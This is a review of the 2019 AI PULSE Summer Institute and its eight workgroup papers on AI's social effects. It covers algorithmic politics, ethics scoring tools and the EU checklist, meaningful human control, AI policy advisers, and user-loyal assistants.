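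Panagia asked whether algorithms are political at all. The intuitive answer is no, since they are mathematical procedures that people can use for political ends, much as they use census data to redraw voting districts. As Parson and colleagues summarise it, Panagia argued that algorithms order the world by arranging relations among people and between people and things. He thought that many critics on the left took too narrow a view in treating algorithms as tools with which some people dominate others. His title, "The Algorithm Dispositif", uses a French term associated with the philosopher Michel Foucault for an arrangement of institutions, objects and ideas that shapes what people do.

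A dating app, for example, affects which couples form by controlling who sees whom, even if nobody is using it to oppress anyone. Panagia's account can cover this case, which is hard to explain with an account based only on domination. But Panagia's account is broad enough to include a railway timetable, which also arranges relations among people and things. Calling an algorithm political in this sense starts an inquiry into what it arranges, and the answer may be unimportant.

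### "Bezos World" and "Levelers"

Lempert (2019) made the most ambitious argument of the seven in *Bezos World Or Levelers*. He thought job training and a universal basic income would only "nibble around the edges" of what AI might do, so he described two very different societies in 2050. In Bezos World, named after the founder of Amazon, present trends continue. Machines do the work, life is comfortable and convenient, and the few people who own the machines have most of the wealth and power.

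The alternative takes its name from a movement in the English Civil War that saw markets as a route to equality. Lempert, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argued that this view was once reasonable. A craftsman who could choose his customers was freer than one who worked for a lord, and as late as the mid-nineteenth century Abraham Lincoln could imagine a country of small independent proprietors. Industrialisation ended that hope, because railways and factories needed large organisations, and most people went to work for a boss.

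Economists explain large firms partly by transaction costs, the trouble and expense of finding people, agreeing terms and coordinating their work. Lempert reasoned that if AI reduces these costs, people may not need such firms. A small team could use AI to find partners with the right skills, rent a 3D-printing plant and make a car. Uber then had about 10,000 full-time employees and 750,000 American drivers. In Levelers, drivers could find passengers through competing databases, without Uber. Workers would hire capital instead of the reverse. Lempert added that a strong government might have to break up monopolies to preserve this arrangement.

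He then asked what kinds of algorithm would help. Most well-known systems follow a pattern he called "predict-then-act". The designer gives the system a goal, and the system predicts the results of each possible action and picks the best one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves this way. The approach works well when everyone agrees on the goal, but it leaves people little to do after they have set it.

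Lempert preferred "agree-on-decision" algorithms, which he knew from his own work on climate and other public policy. Suppose a coastal town is deciding whether to build a sea wall. Residents disagree about how far the sea will rise and about whether homes or beaches matter more. An agree-on-decision system tests each plan against many forecasts and many goals, rather than choosing one of each for the residents. They use the results to look for a plan they can all accept for now, and may change their minds along the way.

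Lempert based this preference on the economist Amartya Sen's view of freedom. A quiet day at home is different from a day under house arrest, even if the person does the same things. An algorithm that always picks the right option for someone could therefore still leave that person worse off in one important respect. Lempert admitted that companies have little reason to build the kind he preferred, since they generally want customers to buy things and workers to follow instructions. He suggested new research institutions, pilot projects in a few industries and government policies to help such experiments grow, as renewable energy quotas do for wind and solar power.

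Lempert also said that better algorithms alone could not bring about Levelers, and the years since have shown how much else it would need. Many people now use the same few AI models, and a sole trader can get help from them that once required a staff. This is the cheap coordination that Lempert wanted. But a handful of companies own the strongest models, so a society of small proprietors might depend on those companies as drivers depend on Uber. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) lists global scalability among the features that could make AI unlike earlier waves of automation, and scalability tends to favour large suppliers. AI agents are also closer to predict-then-act than to anything Lempert recommended.

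The hardest problem for Levelers is that its independent proprietors must have something to sell. Lower transaction costs help a driver who wants to work without Uber, but only until cars drive themselves. Lempert knew that Uber was investing heavily in automation, and he expected technology to create new kinds of work, but he did not say what people would do better or more cheaply than machines. If that turns out to be very little, equality would depend on who owns the machines, and better algorithms for joint decisions would matter mainly as a way for citizens to decide who should own them. Lempert and Parson returned to the Levelers idea with a workgroup in Edmonton the following summer.

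## How did the 2019 Summer Institute work, and what did it produce?

Parson was on a year's sabbatical at the University of Victoria, in western Canada, when he learned that CIFAR wanted to extend its support for AI from technical research to social effects and regulation. He told Amii that he then consulted two Canadian colleagues on the technical side of the field, Fyshe and Lizotte, and the three submitted a proposal for the Summer Institute. CIFAR and AI PULSE sponsored the institute jointly, and Amii hosted it.

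Parson, one of the organisers, wanted to study AI's middle-range effects, which he described as five, ten or twenty years away. He said fellow organisers Fyshe and Lizotte cared more about ethical guidelines that students and practitioners could follow in their current work. Holding the institute just before a 300-person summer school on machine learning helped bring technical researchers into the discussions.

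Accounts of the institute's size differ. In *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, the organisers counted 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students. Amii's *Wrapping up an exciting two weeks of AI excellence in Alberta* mentions only "40 interdisciplinary experts". Both figures may be right if Amii left out the students. Amii had promised 30 graduate students and early-career researchers in *Summer Institute for AI Learning Announced* (2019), which would bring the total to about 70.

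### Briefings, then pitches

On the first day, experts gave short briefings on what they thought anyone needed to know to join the debate. The first of four sessions covered the technology, and its speakers included Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the second, on current controversies, Elizabeth Joh spoke about AI in policing. In the third, on governance, Gary Marchant discussed the limits of hard law, and Brenda Leong discussed the limits of corporate ethics boards. The last session covered larger and more distant effects, and Robert Lempert spoke about how the design of algorithms might shape society.

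After that the organisers gave up most of their control. Anyone, however junior, could propose a project by posting a statement and making a short pitch. The organisers asked for projects that were important, did not repeat existing work and could make progress in the time available, but a project could take any form, including a newspaper article or a story. Participants made twelve proposals and formed eight workgroups by choosing which projects to work on.

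The groups worked for a day and a half, and everyone met each half-day to report progress and ask for help. After a few more weeks of polishing, AI PULSE published all eight papers in September 2019. The organisers called this way of publishing "explicitly half-baked".

### A score for ethics

By 2019 there were many lists of ethical principles for AI, similar but not identical, with no clear reason to adopt one over another. They were also so general that an engineer could agree with them and still not know what to do. Two of the workgroups addressed this problem without having planned to, and they took nearly opposite approaches.

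In *Creating a Tool to Reproducibly Estimate the Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Jordan, Fazelpour and colleagues tried to turn principles into numerical scores. They split each principle into areas of concern, then wrote questions about practices that an assessor could observe. Each answer has a value on a scale and each question has a weight, and the weighted values add up to a score for the principle. They tried the method on human rights and bias, and suggested that it would also work for safety, explainability and other principles.

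Suppose a company wants a bias score for software that screens job applicants. The questions and numbers in this example are invented. Answers run from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Question | Answer | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer compare error rates for men and women? | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Did anyone outside the company check the results? | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Can a rejected applicant get a person to review the decision? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

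The software gets 18 points out of 24, or 75 per cent. If the company reverses the weights, so that human review counts for 3 and error rates for 1, the same software gets 10 points, or 42 per cent. The organisers acknowledged that the choice of weights was unsettled, and in this example the weights matter as much as the answers.

Adding up the answers causes another problem, because good marks on two questions can hide a zero on the third. A company could deal with this by setting a minimum score for the most important questions. Jordan and colleagues knew that people might read too much precision into a score or use it to end a discussion early, but they defended the method as a way to start a discussion about a particular product. That seems right, since a manager who sees a zero for human review at least knows what to ask about next.

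### The case against the checklist

The other group examined an official attempt at much the same thing. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". The guidelines call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and they set seven requirements:

- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
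- it works reliably and safely
- it protects privacy and handles data properly
- its workings are open to examination
- it treats different groups of people fairly
- it is good for society and the environment
- someone answers for what it does

The guidelines ended with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for developers. In *From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand*, Geoffrey Rockwell and five colleagues explained why they thought the checklist would not work. They chose the checklist because they expected the guidelines to influence European regulation, which often affects companies elsewhere.

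Rockwell's group mainly compared ethical AI with aviation and space flight. A checklist helps a pilot because people know how an aircraft works, what tends to go wrong and what a good outcome is. The group argued that none of this was true of ethical AI. Many items on the list were ambiguous, so a company could tick every box and wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the risks.

The group also worried that a company might hand the list to its lawyers, who would look for answers they could defend later. Regulators or judges might then treat a completed list as a safe harbour, clearing the company of blame because it had followed the procedure. The group thought the list was unlikely ever to lead a company to abandon an attractive project, as a serious ethical review sometimes must. They much preferred the guidelines' broader "guiding questions", because these encouraged people to keep thinking.

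The aviation comparison goes a little too far. Some parts of AI ethics are fairly routine, such as checking whether anyone has measured error rates for different groups, and a checklist can keep a busy team from forgetting them. The objection about stopping is harder to answer. It also applies to the scoring tool, since a company can't use a score of 42 per cent to decide whether to go ahead unless someone has set a pass mark beforehand.

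The two groups never debated this with each other. The organisers thought each paper contained hints of how to remedy the other's weaknesses, but the schedule left almost no time for groups to discuss one another's work.

### Do such assessments work?

The EU's experts published a revised checklist in July 2020. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020), an organisation first assesses how its system affects fundamental rights, then answers questions under each of the seven requirements. One question is whether the organisation has processes to test for, monitor and correct infringements of freedom of expression. A company with a very weak process could truthfully say yes, so the ambiguity remained. But starting with rights makes it more likely that someone will question the whole project before getting into the details.

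The EU AI Act later supplied what the checklist lacked by banning some uses of AI outright. But *The European Union's AI Act*, an account of the law, objects that many of the law's main provisions leave important regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight, which is close to what Rockwell's group had feared.

Scored questionnaires have continued to appear. NASA held a workshop where participants tried out a model for quantifying the ethical quality of AI. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, has an online "AI Ethics Evaluator", which DCO (2025) presented in a policy paper on human rights. Users rate the severity and likelihood of various risks, then get a chart of the results with recommended safeguards. The evaluator is a fuller version of what Jordan and colleagues sketched in Edmonton. Organisations clearly want such tools, but this isn't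 evidence that the tools make AI safer.

Recent research is mostly about whether people can use these assessments. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho found in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) that practitioners had been slow to adopt ethical principles, partly because of abstract language and a lack of practical guidance. In response, they designed another tool with people from industry. Finch and Butt reviewed how poorly the available frameworks suit organisations with few resources in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025).

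There are few established ways to check compliance, even with legally binding requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) reports that concrete links between the Act's general requirements and checks that someone can carry out "remain limited", and that EU countries are unevenly prepared as a result. This partly supports both workgroups. Rockwell's group was right that a list of general questions leaves the hard work undone, and Jordan's group correctly identified that work as turning principles into observable practices.

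There is little direct evidence that either kind of assessment reduces harm. A good test would compare similar products built with and without an assessment, and count the projects that companies changed or dropped because of one.

### When should a person stay in control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes mainly from debates about autonomous weapons. McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how to achieve such control in other fields too, and they covered the windows of Amii's boardroom with notes on what could go wrong. They then realised that they had not settled why anyone should want human control, so *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* is about that question instead.

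In their account, control is meaningful when a person's part in a decision is more than superficial. For example, an official who approves hundreds of computer recommendations an hour is "in the loop" but has no time to disagree with any of them.

McCoy and colleagues divided the benefits into performance and responsibility. People can cope with cases that a system's designers did not foresee. Australia's automated "robo-debt" system often overestimated what people owed if their income varied a lot. It averaged income over the year, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars in one half and nothing in the other appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were properly claiming welfare. A person looking at the file could notice this. People also tend to make different mistakes from machines, so each can catch some of the other's.

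A separate reason is responsibility. Many people think that only a human should make certain moral decisions, such as whether to kill someone or how long to imprison them. McCoy and colleagues noted that it may also be unclear under American law whether anyone is liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen.

Human control also has drawbacks. It takes time, handing control back and forth can be difficult, and people may be biased or worse at the task. It can also make a system less predictable. McCoy and colleagues imagined self-driving cars passing through a junction at high speed, each relying on the others to behave predictably. If any passenger could grab the wheel, all the cars would have to slow down, even if that passenger usually had good judgement.

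The balance differs between the group's three fields. In aviation, pilots are a frequent cause of accidents and can lose their skills when the autopilot does most of the flying, but most people still want them there in case it fails. With weapons, the moral argument matters most, and it would still apply if machines chose targets more accurately than soldiers. A strict enough standard would amount to a ban, since a weapon that must wait for a person's considered judgement on every target is hardly autonomous. Medicine gets little attention in the draft beyond a mention of surgical robots, although the team included a medical student and had expertise in radiology. In medicine, the argument from performance could support either side, because a radiologist who can overrule a program will correct some of its errors and introduce new ones, and only a trial can show which effect is larger.

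McCoy and colleagues did not offer a way to weigh moral responsibility against performance. Distinguishing the two is still useful because it helps identify a bad compromise, in which an organisation keeps a person in place mainly to take the blame. This can settle who is liable, but it doesn't improve any decisions.

### An AI adviser for ministers

In *Siri Humphrey*, Armstrong, Beretta and colleagues asked whether AI could replace the policy analysts who advise politicians. The title refers to Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior civil servant in the British comedy *Yes, Minister*.

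They started from a survey that described five types of analyst. The "synthesizer" gathers and summarises information, the "technician" works with raw data, the "connector" builds support for a policy, the "listener" finds out how people feel about it, and the "entrepreneur" comes up with new ideas. Government analysts identified most with the synthesizer and least with the technician.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI could take over much of the work of these two types. The other roles depend more on personal relationships, and a minister has to trust an adviser before the advice makes any difference. They used three examples to explore the limits. AI could summarise the arguments about banning the Chinese company Huawei from Canada's 5G network, but more data would not settle a single yes-or-no decision with diplomatic consequences. It could predict surges in hospital emergency rooms,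 but this would help only if managers were free to move staff. It could do more for local buses, by changing routes in response to passengers' requests.

They believed that a system for writing briefing notes was already feasible in 2019. A search would collect reports and articles, and Google's language model BERT would pick out passages relevant to the minister's question. A text generator like OpenAI's GPT-2 would then write several drafts. A human analyst would choose one, correct it and send it to the minister, and the system would learn from the analyst's choices and the minister's comments.

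The technical part of this plan is now out of date, since a single current model can search, select and write, but the concern about selection still applies. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that deciding what to leave out of a briefing involves judgement and bias, and that a system trained on old briefings would learn both. They gave the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which only about two dozen American clinicians had trained to give advice on treating cancer.

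They concluded that AI should assist analysts rather than replace them, and planned an article with the working title "Relax, policy analysts—AI is not going to steal your jobs". But they also warned in their paper that analysts might have to do more work with fewer colleagues. If AI does most of the summarising, a government may keep the analysts ministers trust and hire fewer beginners, who would then have less chance to earn that trust.

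Some of this work continued. Justin Longo, one of the group, later ran an experiment with Mehrdad Safaei to test whether AI could write briefing notes that experts judged useful, and they describe it in an article. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) also favours a partnership between people and machines. It uses a case study on reducing violent crime to show how prompts can take account of a policy's goals, the needs of those affected and the resources available.

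### AI that works for its user

In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) returned to the hope behind Lempert's Levelers that technology and markets could make people both freer and more equal. They asked what kind of AI would help and how to pay for it.

Part of their answer was the approach Lempert preferred, using algorithms that look for decisions acceptable under many forecasts and values. They admitted that nobody had used this approach in machine learning and that its social benefits were conjecture. The newer part was about whom an AI system serves. Amazon's algorithms serve Amazon, and they consider customers' interests mainly when doing so benefits Amazon. Parson and colleagues imagined assistants that would serve only the user, for example by negotiating purchases, renting out the user's idle car or explaining the user's legal rights.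 An AI agent could also bargain with ride-hailing companies for drivers.

This is hard even if the maker is honest. People often want things they later regret, so a good assistant would sometimes have to push back, and the group compared it to a wise parent or a life coach. It would also have to refuse to help a user commit a crime. When many assistants bargain with one another, the most aggressive could win more for its owner but leave people worse off overall, so the group thought some collective rules were necessary. Each of these limits is sensible, but together they give whoever sets them a good deal of influence over the user, even though the plan was meant to increase liberty.

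The other difficulty was money. An assistant that really serves its user gives up the profits that come from steering people, so investors have little reason to fund it. The group cited as a warning OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and then created a for-profit company because it could not raise enough capital. They suggested starting with donations, crowdfunding and open-source software, and first targeting the products that make the largest excess profits or attract the most complaints. Developers might also use patents and other intellectual property to get established, after making a binding promise to give them up on a fixed date.

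General-purpose assistants have since become common, so the group was right about the kind of product people would want. But its first condition, loyalty to the user, has proved much harder to achieve than the technology. Users can't easily tell whether a recommendation serves them or the company that made the assistant.

### Essays, lessons and an imaginary app

Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019) could not agree on a single account of agency, the capacity to act, so *AI & Agency* is a set of short essays. Jon Bowen argued that agency lies in adapting one's behaviour when something blocks a goal. For example, a dropped object stops when it hits the ground, but a person who wants to go deeper can fetch a shovel. Osonde Osoba treated agency as close to a useful fiction for assigning responsibility, and wondered whether the concept would survive as science traces people's actions to outside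 causes. Abeba Birhane argued that agency comes in degrees and that privileged people have more of it, partly because they can more easily avoid or overrule automated decisions.

"AI Without Math" was the start of an online course for people who must make decisions about AI but lack mathematical training. The group wrote with judges and journalists in mind and used no formulas. It explained four ideas, including linear regression and the neural networks used to recognise images.

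The navigation group published a mock press release for "Mob.ly", an app that would choose the least mentally tiring route. According to the abstract on eScholarship, the app would reduce road rage without making journeys less efficient. The group was criticising existing apps for sending traffic through quiet residential streets to minimise each driver's travel time. The organisers concluded more generally that institutions often provide benefits outside their official purpose, as when armies train disadvantaged young people, and that automating decisions around the official purpose may put these benefits at risk.

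### Was it a "nearly ideal model"?

The organisers concluded that the institute was, with small exceptions, a "nearly ideal model" for making progress on AI and society and on similar problems. They found the results "astonishing" for less than two full days of work by newly formed groups. They also wrote that two weeks later one of them convened a successful institute on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

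This is weak evidence because the organisers were judging their own event, and Parson had also worked on one of the papers. Their introduction includes no survey of participants or comparison with another kind of meeting. The geoengineering institute suggests that the format can work for a different subject, but that judgement was also an organiser's own. The 2019 organisers acknowledged that luck had played a large part and that success would depend on who took part and how much time they had.

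The papers are better evidence. Eight groups, many with students, each produced something readable, and the best papers raised questions that people are still working on. A conventional conference would probably not have produced both the scoring tool and the attack on the checklist, since organisers usually choose the topics in advance. But an ideal format would also have given those two groups an afternoon to debate each other.

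The organisers wanted to start lasting collaborations, so the work done afterwards is a harder test of the institute's success. All eight groups planned to continue, and the organisers promised to add links to their finished work. Longo's experiment with Safaei followed up the question behind *Siri Humphrey*, though Safaei had not been in the workgroup. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* also appeared in UCLA's series of public law research papers, but this was the same 2019 paper. Members of the other groups may well have published later work under different titles, which would be difficult to trace back to the three-day institute in Edmonton.

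Amii called the 2019 event the "inaugural" Summer Institute, and the organisers called it the first, so they evidently intended to hold more. The AI PULSE series contains no papers from a second institute, though a later one could have published its work elsewhere. The series also contains no independent evaluation of the first.
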